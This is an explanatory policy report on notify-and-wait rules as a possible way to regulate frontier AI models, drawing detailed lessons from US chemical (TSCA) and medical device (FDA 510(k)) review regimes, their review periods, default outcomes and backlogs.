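# Notify-and-wait rules for frontier AI: advance notice, review periods and regulator objections

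## What a notify-and-wait rule is

Under a notify-and-wait rule, a firm that plans to do something risky must tell a regulator and then wait for a fixed period. It may go ahead when the period ends, unless the regulator has objected. The United States applies rules of this kind to company mergers and many clinical trials, and once applied one to new industrial chemicals. Whether a similar rule would suit frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, is an open question.

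A notify-and-wait rule has four legal parts. First, the firm has a duty to give notice before it acts. Second, it may not act until a fixed period, the objection window, has ended. Third, the regulator has the power to object during the window, and an objection keeps the ban in place. Fourth, if the window closes without an objection, the firm has a right to proceed and needs no further confirmation from anyone. A system that lacks one or two of these parts is a different kind of rule, though it often has a very similar name.

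### One release under five systems

Suppose a company wants to release a new model to paying customers on 1 June. Where the law requires a wait, it lasts 30 days, so the company files on 1 May. The table shows what happens to the release under five systems in two scenarios. In the first, the regulator's staff never review the filing. In the second, they learn in late May that the model would give real help to someone making a dangerous pathogen.

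| System | What the company must do first | The regulator stays silent | The regulator learns of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | File a notice, on 31 May if it likes | Release on 1 June | Release on 1 June; officials can warn the public or turn to some other law |
| Notice and a wait, no power to object | File by 1 May | Release on 1 June | Release on 1 June, but officials have had time to prepare for it |
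| Notify-and-wait | File by 1 May | Release on 1 June | The regulator objects and the company may not release |
| Licensing | Apply and obtain a yes | No release; the company keeps waiting | The regulator refuses |
| Emergency power to stop | Nothing | Release on 1 June | The regulator orders a halt, before or after 1 June |

The emergency power's strength in the last column depends on the regulator knowing about the danger. If the regulator has only a power to stop, the company doesn't have to supply the evidence, and officials may first hear of the model when the public does. If the rule requires a wait but gives no power to object, officials know what is coming but can only prepare for it.

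Licensing for AI usually means more than a regulator's yes or no. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for a regime in which the regulator makes a firm run tests and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step. This definition requires both testing and a veto. A notify-and-wait rule that required test results in the notice would come close to meeting it, and opponents could fairly point that out.

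### Why silence matters more than the label

Licensing and notify-and-wait give different results only when the regulator doesn't decide in time. The default outcome is the legal result if the regulator has not acted when the period ends. Either the firm may proceed, or it must keep waiting for approval. If the firm may proceed, the public bears the risk that a slow or understaffed regulator never read the notice, and officials must find a reason to intervene. If the firm must wait, it bears the delay and has to persuade officials to say yes.

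Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, make the same distinction. Their spectrum of American permits runs from activities that are "permitted until prohibited" to activities that are "prohibited until permitted". They put notice-of-intent systems near the permissive end, since the applicant tells the agency its plans and may proceed unless the agency moves to halt the activity. They still count these systems as a kind of permit. Their legal test covers any arrangement, whatever its name, in which an agency, acting under a statute and subject to the courts, uses its discretion to allow what the law would otherwise forbid.

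Official names are a poor guide to whether a rule is notify-and-wait. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants pesticide makers a "registration", but this is a licence, which the agency gives only after determining that the product will cause no unreasonable harm. Makers of moderate-risk medical devices file a "premarket notification", the 510(k), but under the rule as FindLaw reproduced it in January 2025, they may not sell the device until the Food and Drug Administration issues an order in their favour. A telecoms company in Europe operates under a "general authorisation", but the European Union's telecoms code forbids governments to make the company obtain a decision before it starts. If a country requires a notification, the company may begin as soon as it has sent one. Under the process described in the Polish government's *Silent approval procedure*, a business files an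 "application", but the rule is in effect notify-and-wait, because the law treats the application as approved if the authority neither decides nor objects by the deadline.

In American securities law, companies usually give up their right to proceed when the regulator is silent. A company that wants to sell new shares to the public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the U.S. Code, the statement takes effect on the twentieth day after filing, even if the SEC says nothing. But the typical filing contains a "delaying amendment", a paragraph that postpones the effective date until the SEC declares the statement effective. As the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) explained, a company that omits this paragraph must file a complete statement, including the price, 20 days before it can confirm sales, and every amendment restarts the count. This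 is impractical for a traditional share offering, where the price is set at the end.

Then the federal government shut down on 1 October 2025, and SEC staff stopped reviewing these filings and declaring them effective. Companies that could set their terms early could remove the delaying paragraph and let the 20 days run. Traditional offerings had stalled in the 2018–19 shutdown, and Sullivan & Cromwell expected the same again if this one went on for long. The same statute thus worked as a permission system in September and, for some filers, as a notice system in October. Under a neighbouring provision of the U.S. Code, the SEC can also suspend a registration statement at any time, even after the 20 days, for a material untruth or omission. It must first give notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

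### What a drafter has to settle

Seven choices fix any notify-and-wait rule.

- The triggering event: the act that a firm may not take without notice, such as starting a training run or releasing a model.
- The contents of the notice. The European telecoms code allows eight items, from the firm's name to an estimated starting date, and none of them concerns risk. A notice for a frontier model could run to hundreds of pages of test results.
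- The length of the window, including the moment it opens, whether the regulator may extend it, and what allows stopping the clock, which means pausing or restarting the period, usually because information is missing.
- The grounds for objection: what the regulator must show, and how firmly, before it can block the firm.
- The default outcome.
- Secrecy: which parts of the notice the regulator keeps from the public and from competitors.
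- Appeal: who can challenge an objection, before whom, and whether anyone can challenge a failure to object.

The European Union's Services Directive shows how these choices interact. Under its rules on authorisations, national authorities must fix a period for their decision and publish it in advance. The period starts only when the applicant has submitted all the documents, and the authority may extend it once, for a limited time and with reasons, before it expires. If the authority does not respond in time, the applicant is treated as authorised, unless an overriding public interest justifies a different arrangement. A refusal must come with full reasons and be open to challenge in court. Under terms like these, the list of required documents matters as much as the number of days, because a missing document can delay the start of the period by months. The directive's definition of an authorisation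 scheme also includes procedures that end in "an implied decision", so a government that treats silence as consent must still follow the rules on authorisations for the services the directive covers.

### How developers build and release a frontier model

A legislator could attach the duty to notify to any of several stages before a model's release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes these stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside the network until its output improves. These strengths are numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The term "training run" covers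 this computation and any later one that produces a major new version of the model.

In post-training, the developer refines the pretrained model, for instance by training it further on selected examples or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Between rounds of this work, developers run evaluations, which test how useful the model is or whether it has dangerous abilities. They also add scaffolding, which is software that lets the model plan, use tools and act on a computer. Post-training and scaffolding can both change what the model is able to do, so an evaluation of the pretrained model alone may miss an ability that appears later.

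A developer's own staff can use a model before any outsider sees it. The same report notes that outsiders know little about the systems that companies use internally in this way. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, already addresses internal use separately. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a frontier model, and its yearly safety framework must assess catastrophic risk from internal use.

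A company can release a model to others in two main ways. It can offer the model as a service, through a website or a programming interface (API), and keep the weights on its own computers, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. A company that offers a service can change the model after release, and often does, so the version in use in August may differ from the one described in a May notice. The form of release matters for a rule about timing because a regulator that acts late can still order a company to shut down a service, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

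### Compute as a legal threshold

A notify-and-wait rule has to specify the few models it covers. Legislators have mostly used a compute threshold, which is a number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a duty applies. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) counts as posing systemic risk unless shown otherwise. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set the threshold for a reporting duty at 10^26 operations.

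The case for compute is largely practical. In *Regulating the AI Frontier* (2023), a report on a series of expert workshops, Toner and Fist observed that training compute closely tracks capability for a given type of model. It is also fairly easy to define, measure and verify. Because the largest runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, a high threshold exempts small developers. Compute also suits an advance notice rule because developers have to plan their computing before a run begins, when no evaluation results exist yet.

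Toner and Fist also expected companies to be creative in how they count training compute. They compared this to the US requirement to report bank transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into small ones. It therefore matters a great deal what counts toward the total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that the AI Act counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation before deployment, whereas the executive order left it unclear how to treat fine-tuning.

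A harder problem is that capability increasingly comes from computation at the time of use, when a model works longer on a question or tries it many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU, US federal and UK instruments and found that none of them attached a duty to this kind of compute. In its illustration, an ability that would take 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that can sample and reason at length, which would put the second model below both thresholds. Researchers disagree on the remedy. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some would keep compute thresholds if legislators design them well, some would drop them as poor proxies for risk, and some would use them only alongside measures closer to the risk itself. The third position seems the most workable for a notice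 rule. Developers would have to file if they passed a compute threshold, and officials would then judge the risk from the contents of the filing.

### Why people look for a middle path

Registration is relatively easy to legislate. At the workshops that Toner and Fist described, a registry of large models seemed ready to set up, while licences to train such models did not, partly because agencies lacked staff who understood the technology. But a registry doesn't give officials the power to delay or stop a model. An official who reads an alarming entry has to find another law to act under, perhaps within days.

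Licensing lets a regulator block a model, but it needs a regulator able to approve every model the law covers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 81 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 with more than 10^25. A licensing law set at either level would require a decision on each of those models. Under notify-and-wait, the regulator could sort the notices, let most review periods expire without objecting, and assign its few experts to the handful of models that look dangerous. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that they are better at judging whether a company's precautions are adequate than at writing detailed rules. A regulator reviewing a notice would be judging precautions rather than writing rules.

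A notify-and-wait rule reduces the number of decisions a regulator has to make, but it doesn't make each decision easier. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval depends on conditions that frontier AI meets poorly: a clearly defined product, tests that measure known harms, and development that the regulator can observe. A regulator that wants to object within 30 days needs most of the same conditions. Without them, it will let the review period expire for dangerous and harmless models alike, and the rule will only record models and delay them.

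## New chemicals in the United States: from silence as consent to a required finding

For forty years, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 let a company make or import a new industrial chemical if it notified the EPA and the agency did not object within 90 days. In 2016 Congress kept the notice and the 90 days but reversed the default, so a company must now wait until the EPA has made a finding about the chemical's risk. This is a rare case of one agency reviewing the same kind of notice under both defaults. Congress changed the rules on evidence at the same time, however, so differences between the two periods may not be due to the default alone.

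### One notice under the 1976 law

Suppose a company in the 1990s planned to start making a detergent ingredient on 1 October. The chemical counted as "new" if it was not on the EPA's inventory of substances in commerce. If it was new, Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) required the company to file a premanufacture notice (PMN) at least 90 days before starting production, by 3 July.

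The notice covered the chemical's identity, production process, expected volume, intended uses, by-products and disposal, and workers' likely exposure. Under the pre-2016 text of the U.S. Code, the company also had to submit any test data in its possession or control on health and environmental effects, and describe any other data it knew of or could reasonably find. It did not have to run any tests unless a separate rule required them.

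The EPA published a short announcement within five working days, giving only the chemical's generic class unless the public interest called for more. Its staff had until 1 October to finish the review. The agency could extend the period for good cause by up to 90 days in total, to 30 December, but it had to publish its reasons, and a court could review the extension.

If the EPA did nothing, the company could start on 1 October without a letter or certificate. Section 5 did not require the EPA to approve a chemical. It banned manufacture only by companies that had not given 90 days' notice, so the ban no longer applied once that period ended. The EPA did not have to explain its inaction, except for certain new uses of listed chemicals and for chemicals under special data requirements. Marrapese, Watson and Amick (2026), in *What the “New TSCA” Has Accomplished*, described the outcomes of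 these reviews as "a veritable mystery to outsiders".

The EPA had two ways to object. Under section 5(e), it had to determine that it knew too little for a reasoned evaluation. It also had to determine either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that the company would make it in substantial quantities and people or the environment would be substantially exposed to it. The EPA could then issue a "proposed order" to ban or limit the chemical.

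The EPA had to issue such an order at least 45 days before the review period ended, so by 17 August in this example. The company then had 30 days to file objections, and if it stated them specifically enough, the order did not take effect. The EPA then had to ask a federal district court for an injunction, unless the objections convinced it that its findings were unjustified. If both sides used all their time, the EPA had 15 days left before production could begin. If the court needed longer to decide on the injunction, it could issue a temporary restraining order in the meantime.

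Section 5(f) applied if the EPA had a reasonable basis to conclude that a chemical would present an unreasonable risk before an ordinary regulation could protect against it. The agency could then limit the chemical's volume or uses through a proposed rule that took effect on publication. To ban the chemical outright, it needed either an injunction or a proposed order, which the company could block by objecting. Apart from those immediate limits, the EPA had to go to court to enforce its objection to a chemical if the company resisted.

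### Few data, and a circular test for getting more

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the system after a quarter-century of reviews. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), the EPA estimated that most notices contained no test data and only about 15% contained health or safety data. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, reported that 67% of notices filed under the old law had no test data, 85% had no health data and more than 95% had no data on harm to wildlife and plants.

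Companies had little reason to do more testing. Tests could take more than a year, and some cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The review period was 90 days whether or not a notice included test data, and a company that did run a test had to submit the result, good or bad.

The EPA filled the gap using models that compared a new chemical with tested chemicals of similar molecular structure. The models' accuracy varied by property. A joint study by the EPA and the European Union in 1993 compared the predictions with European test data and found that the models were good at identifying chemicals that degrade slowly but worse at identifying those that degrade readily. In 2001 the manufacturer PPG Industries checked predictions for a group of polymers. The predictions were highly accurate for toxicity to rainbow trout but wrong in about a quarter of cases for algae growth. EPA officials told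 GAO that the models erred on the side of caution and served as a screen. About 20% of notices went on to a detailed review.

TSCA made it difficult for the EPA to order the missing tests. Under section 4, the agency could require testing only by issuing a regulation. It first had to find that existing data were insufficient, that testing was necessary, and that the chemical either might present an unreasonable risk or had substantial production and exposure. Marrapese and colleagues, writing about chemicals already on the market, noted that the risk finding "frequently required the very information the agency sought to collect". By 2005 the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were in commerce when its reviews began in 1979.

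Section 5(e) created a similar problem for new chemicals, since the agency's ignorance was not enough to justify an order. The EPA could still rely on expected volume and exposure, or argue by analogy from a similar chemical that was harmful. An order was probably hardest to justify for a chemical with an unfamiliar structure and a modest production volume, because neither argument worked well. A regulator of frontier AI would often face the same difficulty with a new model whose capabilities are hard to predict from those of the most similar existing models.

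Notices also went out of date. The EPA judged exposure from the company's own estimates of volume and use, which could change substantially once production began. The company did not have to update its estimates unless the EPA had issued a special rule for that chemical, and the EPA issued such rules for only a small percentage of chemicals.

By 2005 the EPA had reviewed more than 40,000 new-chemical submissions, and companies had gone on to make about 20,000 of the substances. It is hard to establish how much harm the default itself did. EDF's *Myths and Facts on the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* blames the 90-day "shot clock" for letting unsafe chemicals such as PFAS, a family of very persistent compounds, into commerce. But the EPA did screen the notices it received. A longer period would have helped if a dangerous chemical passed because time ran out before anyone had studied it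 properly, but not if the EPA lacked the data that would have revealed the danger.

### What Congress changed in 2016

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act became law in June 2016. Under the current U.S. Code, a company must still file a notice and wait, but it can now start only after the EPA has reviewed the notice, made one of five findings and taken the action that finding requires.

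| The EPA's finding | What the EPA must do | When the company may start |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | Restrict or ban it under section 5(f) | Only within the restrictions, if there is no ban |
| The EPA has too little information for a reasoned evaluation | Issue an order under section 5(e) | Only in compliance with the order |
| Information is insufficient and the chemical may present an unreasonable risk | Issue an order under section 5(e) | Only in compliance with the order |
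| Production will be substantial, and so may release or human exposure | Issue an order under section 5(e) | Only in compliance with the order |
| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | Publish a statement of the finding | At once, even if the 90 days have not ended |

The last row shows the affirmative determination that the 1976 law did not require. The EPA may not consider costs when it judges risk, and it must consider groups more exposed or more susceptible than the general population.

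Congress made some of the largest changes through small edits to the old text. In section 5(e), it replaced an "and" with an "or", so a lack of information alone is now enough to justify restricting a chemical. It replaced "may issue a proposed order" with "shall issue an order". It also deleted the company's power to block an order by objecting, along with the procedure for seeking an injunction. Congress kept the rule that an order must come at least 45 days before the review period ends, so without an extension the EPA has only 45 days to reach its conclusion.

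Congress also made it easier for the EPA to demand data. Under the current text of section 4 in the U.S. Code, the agency can order new testing if it needs the information to review a notice, without first showing that the chemical may be risky. As of June 2026, it had issued no section 4 orders since October 2024, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

Together these edits shifted the burden of missing information from the public to the company. A notice without data used to make it harder for the EPA to object, but now it leads to restrictions or a longer wait. Congress could have made that change and still treated the EPA's silence as consent, by letting the agency object because a notice contained too little information.

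### What happens when the EPA is late

If the review period ends without a finding, section 5(a)(4) of the act requires the EPA to refund the company's fee, unless the agency certifies that the company withheld required information or unduly delayed the review. The EPA must still make the finding.

Section 5(a)(1) bars a company from starting manufacture until the EPA has made a finding. Section 5(a)(4) keeps that bar in place if the EPA misses its deadline, since the delay relieves neither the agency nor the company of its duties. It also prevents the EPA from reducing its backlog by treating overdue notices as withdrawn.

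Section 5(a)(1) has a flaw that drafters of other rules could avoid. It refers to a finding made "within the applicable review period". Read literally, a late finding would never lift the ban, and the EPA's continuing duty to decide would be pointless. In practice the agency completes most of its reviews late, and companies rely on the results. A clearer text would state that a finding has the same effect whenever it is made.

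Industry and environmental groups disagree on whether the 90 days are a deadline. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), a web page from the chemical industry's trade association, treats them as one. EDF calls it a myth that TSCA requires the EPA to finish in 90 days, and argues that the 2016 law put the safety finding ahead of speed. The text supports the industry's view that the EPA has a duty to meet the deadline, since the EPA "shall" review the notice and reach a determination within the period. But EDF is right about the consequence of missing it, because Section 5's only penalty for lateness is the refund, which does not let a company start production.

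### Consent orders, new-use rules and exemptions

Few reviews now end in clearance without conditions. Beveridge & Diamond counted only 13 "not likely" findings by the EPA in the first half of 2026, 11 for chemicals and two for genetically modified microorganisms. In every other review it completed, the EPA found that the substance or use "may present an unreasonable risk", which triggers an order under section 5(e).

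Such an order can cap production, rule out certain uses or require protection for workers, and it can allow the company to start while it develops more data. Most of the argument is about these conditions. The EPA negotiates the terms of a consent order with the company, which then signs it. The 2016 text does not require the company's consent, so the agency could impose the order by itself, at the risk of a dispute afterwards.

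An order applies only to the company that filed the notice. Once the chemical is on the inventory, it is no longer new, so another manufacturer could make it without a PMN or an order. The EPA prevents this with a significant new use rule (SNUR). A typical SNUR designates any use outside the order's limits as a "significant new use", and anyone who wants to begin that use must file a notice and wait for a finding. Since 2016 the EPA has had 90 days after an order to start work on a SNUR or publish its reasons for not doing so. It published 64 final and 56 proposed SNURs in the first half of 2026, all for chemicals submitted through PMNs.

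SNURs also address outdated notices by requiring a new notice from anyone who departs from the approved conditions. A frontier AI rule would need a similar requirement for models that change after the review.

A company that will make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can avoid the full process by applying for a low-volume exemption, which has a 30-day review. The company accepts the volume cap and the conditions of the exemption, and the chemical does not join the inventory in the usual way. According to the American Chemistry Council, this and related exemptions make up more than half of annual section 5 applications, and PFAS and certain persistent, toxic chemicals are ineligible. The power to grant the exemption predates the 2016 amendments. The council describes the exemption as a creation of those amendments, but also reports that it worked relatively well before 2016.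 The EPA has also been missing the 30-day target.

The act lets a company make small quantities of a new chemical solely for experiments or product development without filing a notice or waiting, provided that it tells everyone working with the chemical about any health risk it has reason to suspect. So the duty to notify begins with commercial production, after the laboratory work is done.

### Five times as many findings

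In 2005 about one notice in five received a detailed review, but since 2016 every notice has needed a formal finding. On those figures, the number of notices the EPA must take to a full conclusion rose about fivefold. The increase in work was probably smaller, because staff had already screened the other four-fifths and companies now file fewer notices. The American Chemistry Council reports that annual submissions dropped sharply between the 2016 and 2018 fiscal years and have stayed well below the 2016 level.

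GAO found in 2023 that the EPA typically met the 90-day limit less than 10% of the time for reviews completed from 2017 through 2022. There were 1,163 of these reviews, according to the National Law Review, and the share that took 181 days or more ranged from 53% to 90%. That is longer than the statute allows even with the maximum extension. Officials in the EPA's chemicals office said they lacked the capacity to do their work effectively.

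Several organisations publish figures for the backlog, and they count different things.

| Who counted | Date | What the figure covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beveridge & Diamond | 1 June 2026 | The EPA's backlog of section 5 submissions | 571 |
| American Chemistry Council | 28 May 2026 | New chemicals under review | 453 |
| American Chemistry Council | 28 May 2026 | Those more than 90 days old | 416 |
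| American Chemistry Council | 28 May 2026 | Those more than a year old | 307 |
| EDF, from EPA data | Submissions to 2 April 2025 | Cases held up for more than a year | 278 |

The law firm's total is higher, probably because section 5 submissions include notices of new uses and exemption applications as well as PMNs. That total had fallen only slightly, from 584 in January. Another passage on the council's page gives slightly lower totals, 446 under review and 409 overdue, but about 92% are overdue either way. EPA's *Reviewing New Chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* describes the agency's online tool for following individual cases.

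### Who is holding up the reviews

The American Chemistry Council attributes the delay to a review system whose structure, funding and accountability do not match its workload. It credits the EPA's leadership with recent improvements in median review times but argues that administrative measures cannot fix the problem. It says producers commit hundreds of millions of dollars to plants and supply contracts on the assumption that the EPA will decide on time. When a decision is late, the Council says, that capital earns nothing, and companies move research and product launches to countries with a more predictable timetable.

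EDF blames the companies for the delays. In its analysis of EPA data, all 278 cases held up for more than a year were waiting for industry to act, and the average wait was three years. In 78 cases the company was disputing the EPA's assessment of the risk. In 75 the EPA was waiting for the company to sign an order, in another 75 the two sides were negotiating the terms of one, and in the remaining 50 the company had to take some other step. EDF also argues that companies often hold back basic information, such as how they will make the chemical and how many workers it will reach, until the EPA has made a preliminary finding of risk, so the agency has to redo its assessment. By EDF's estimate, such rework raised the EPA's workload in 2025 by 37%, from 228 cases to the equivalent of 313.

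EDF's categories don't fully support its conclusion. In 125 of the 278 cases, the company clearly had to act next. The other 153 were disagreements between the company and the EPA about the risk or the terms. The EPA could have ended many of them by issuing the order without a signature, as the 2016 law allows. More than half of these cases were at the stage of negotiating or signing an order, so part of the delay seems to come from the agency's preference for agreed terms. The analysis also covers only the oldest cases, so it doesn't explain why an ordinary review takes seven or eight months.

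A company that cannot start without a finding has good reason to file a complete notice. If many still file incomplete ones, unclear instructions are likely part of the cause, alongside the tactical delay that EDF describes. For a January 2025 report, GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers whose notices it had picked at random, too few to represent the industry. As Manufacturing Dive reported, one was unsure what to submit because the EPA's guidance dated from June 1997. Some asked for more reviewers, better communication and a clearer timeline.

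Whoever is to blame, a staff shortage now makes companies wait, whereas it once let chemicals through after a light screen. The wait is far easier to see, because each company knows what it is losing, while people exposed to an under-reviewed chemical in the 1990s usually had no way of knowing they had been.

### Reform in 2026

The EPA amended its rules for new-chemical reviews in December 2024. Beveridge & Diamond thought the changes might reduce delays. Opponents have challenged the amendments in the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, which scheduled oral argument for August 2026.

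Individual approvals face lawsuits too. In August 2026, two non-governmental organisations asked the same court to review the EPA's approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). Such a case would have been hard to bring under the 1976 law, because the EPA could then let a chemical through without issuing a decision. The required finding gives outsiders something to challenge and gives the agency a reason to spend longer justifying its decisions.

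The EPA's authority to charge TSCA fees was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and committees in both chambers of Congress prepared drafts that combined a renewal with significant changes to the act. By late June nobody had introduced either draft as a bill. The American Chemistry Council wanted structural changes before the fees expired. EDF replied that only the fee provision needed renewal and called the deadline a "Trojan horse" for weakening the law. In August more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate not to weaken TSCA, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026), a news digest from an association of environmental journalists.

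With the midterm elections approaching, Congress postponed the amendments and passed a stopgap spending law on 2 September that extended the fee authority only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. On 12 November, Aidala (2026) judged in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but was unlikely to make more substantive changes.

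The law therefore still requires the EPA to make a finding, but funding for that work is in doubt. Congressional committees have also been considering cuts to the agency's budget. If its authority to charge fees lapses, the EPA will lose income that helps pay for reviews, and companies that file afterwards will have paid no fee for it to refund when a review is late.

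## Medical devices: how FDA 510(k) clearance works

Under a 1976 law, the makers of most new medical devices had to file a notice, the 510(k), with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 90 days before they started selling. In 1990 Congress required them to wait for an order from the agency as well, so they can no longer start selling just because the 90 days have passed.

Most new devices that need a review go through 510(k) clearance. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, companies filed 4,151 510(k)s in fiscal year 2025, compared with 90 applications for the full approval that high-risk devices need. The FDA's review differs from the EPA's in two ways that matter for drafting AI rules. The FDA compares a new product with one already on sale instead of judging its risk directly, and it almost always meets its deadline because the clock stops while a company answers questions.

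### From notice to clearance

The FDA's first notify-and-wait rule covered drugs. In the winter of 1937–38, a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed at least 100 people. Congress then gave the FDA 60 days to review the safety of each new drug, and the manufacturer could start selling it if the agency found no problem in that time. In 1962 Congress began requiring FDA approval instead (Institute of Medicine, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, 2011).

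Before 1976, the FDA did not review medical devices before sale, apart from a few it classified as drugs, such as contact lenses and bone cement. Several public failures increased concern about devices. By 1975, at least 16 deaths had been reported among users of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sorted devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest, would need the FDA's approval, while makers of other devices only had to give 90 days' notice. Early notices were a few pages long and described the device and the older product it resembled, according to MD+DI's *FDA Regulatory Programs*, a trade-magazine article written about 20 years later.

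The notice let the FDA check which class a new device belonged to. If the device was "substantially equivalent" to one on sale before the 1976 law, it could enter the market on the same terms. Otherwise, it automatically went into Class III. Congress did not define "substantially equivalent", and the FDA had a practical reason to interpret it broadly, because each finding of non-equivalence led to either a full approval review or a reclassification, and the agency lacked the staff for both. By 1988, according to GAO, companies had marketed roughly 36,000 devices and modifications after an FDA review, 94% of them through 510(k).

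The FDA could also miss the deadline and object only after a device was on the market. The magazine MD+DI describes one device that reached the market on the 91st day, before the FDA sent its objection on the 96th.

Congress closed this gap in the *Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990*, which changed the definition of substantial equivalence so that a device qualifies only if the government "by order has found" that it passes the test. A device without such an order stays in Class III, and the company may not sell it without full approval. Companies still had to give 90 days' notice, but they no longer gained a right to sell when the 90 days ended. The act also let the FDA order a company to stop distributing a device that would probably cause serious harm or death. The company can have an informal hearing within ten days of the order, after which the FDA can require a recall.

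Congress stopped treating a regulator's silence as consent for drugs in 1962, for devices in 1990 and for new chemicals in 2016. Complaints about delay followed the device change, as they did the change for chemicals. A later article in MD+DI argued that the 1990 act either contributed to a steep rise in review times and backlogs or failed to prevent it. The act also changed reporting duties and the rules for high-risk devices, so the end of silence as consent may not have been the main cause.

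### The substantial-equivalence test

A company first chooses a predicate, the older device that the FDA will compare with the new one. Almost any lawfully marketed device can be a predicate, unless it reached the market through full approval. The FDA's reviewers then work through up to four questions.

A company that wants to sell an infrared forehead thermometer might name an electronic under-the-tongue thermometer as its predicate.

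| Question | What follows from the answer | The forehead thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the device have the same intended use as the predicate? | If no, it is not equivalent | Yes. Both measure body temperature |
| Does it have the same technological characteristics? | If yes, it is equivalent and the test ends | No. An infrared sensor replaces the contact probe, which is a significant change in design |
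| Does the new technology raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? | If yes, it is not equivalent | Probably not. For both devices, the main question is whether the reading is accurate |
| Do the data show that it is as safe and effective as a lawfully marketed device? | If yes, it is equivalent | The company submits readings from patients with and without fever, taken with both thermometers |

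If the company also advertised that its software could detect sepsis, the device would have a new intended use and would fail at the first question. The company would have to seek full approval or file a "De Novo" request, which asks the FDA to put a novel device of low or moderate risk into a lower class. The FDA received only 69 De Novo requests in fiscal year 2025.

The question about new technology leaves the FDA the most discretion. The 1990 act refers to "different questions" of safety, but the FDA has interpreted this as new types of questions, which makes the test easier to pass. Most devices never reach this question. The Institute of Medicine reported that only about 15% of the Class II and III submissions decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 had new technological characteristics, and that the FDA found nearly all of those equivalent. The FDA can consider safety and effectiveness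 in a 510(k) review only when the technology differs, so for the large majority of devices, reviewers did no more than establish that the new product resembled an old one.

In 1997 Congress narrowed the grounds for objection. The FDA could generally no longer refuse clearance because doctors might use a device for another purpose, or because the factory broke manufacturing rules. When it needed evidence about a change in technology, it could ask only for the "least burdensome" kind. Congress also exempted most Class I devices and some Class II devices from filing, so that reviewers could concentrate on riskier products.

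### What the 90 days count

In return for the fees companies pay, the FDA has committed to deciding 95% of 510(k)s within 90 "FDA days", the calendar days on which a filing is under review at the agency. The count starts on the day the FDA receives a filing complete enough to accept. In fiscal year 2025, about 7% of filings failed this completeness check. If reviewers later find a serious gap, they send an Additional Information letter, which pauses the count until the company replies.

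Suppose the FDA receives a complete filing on 1 March and asks for more information on 25 April, after 55 days. The company needs 66 days to run another test and replies on 30 June. The FDA clears the device 20 days later, on 20 July. The company has waited 141 days, but the FDA has used only 75 of its 90 days.

This example is close to the average. FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) gives a mean of 75.6 FDA days and 65.7 company days for fiscal year 2025 filings decided by 30 June 2026. The FDA met its 90-day goal for 97.9% of filings, but in calendar time at least 60% of the decisions took 102 days or more, and a fifth took at least 237. Reviewers also tend to use the time they have, with at least 40% of the decisions coming between the 85th and the 90th FDA day.

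Companies care about the total wait, so the fee agreement also sets a goal for total time, which the FDA and the industry share. The FDA calculates this total differently from the quarterly average, so the two figures do not match. MedTech Dive (2026) reported another figure from analysts at the investment bank BTIG.

| Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions within 90 FDA days | Filings from fiscal year 2025 | 97.9% (goal: 95%) |
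| Average total time, quarterly data | Filings from fiscal year 2025 | 141 days |
| Total time under the fee agreement | Filings from fiscal year 2023 | 127 days (goal: 128) |
| Total time under the fee agreement | Filings from fiscal year 2024 | 139 days (goal: 124) |
| Average time to clearance, BTIG | First half of 2026 | About 156 days |

A draft of the next fee agreement would lower the total-time goal from 128 days to 112 between 2028 and 2032, according to MedTech Dive. The current agreement already set a goal of 112 days for fiscal year 2025.

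The FDA appears far more punctual than the EPA, partly because of how it measures its performance and partly because fees pay for reviewers. By law, the FDA can spend these fees only on reviews, not on monitoring devices after sale. The Institute of Medicine found that the agency had moved resources away from other work to meet the conditions attached to the fees. A drafter who wants a reliable deadline for AI reviews should expect similar pressure to move staff away from investigating incidents.

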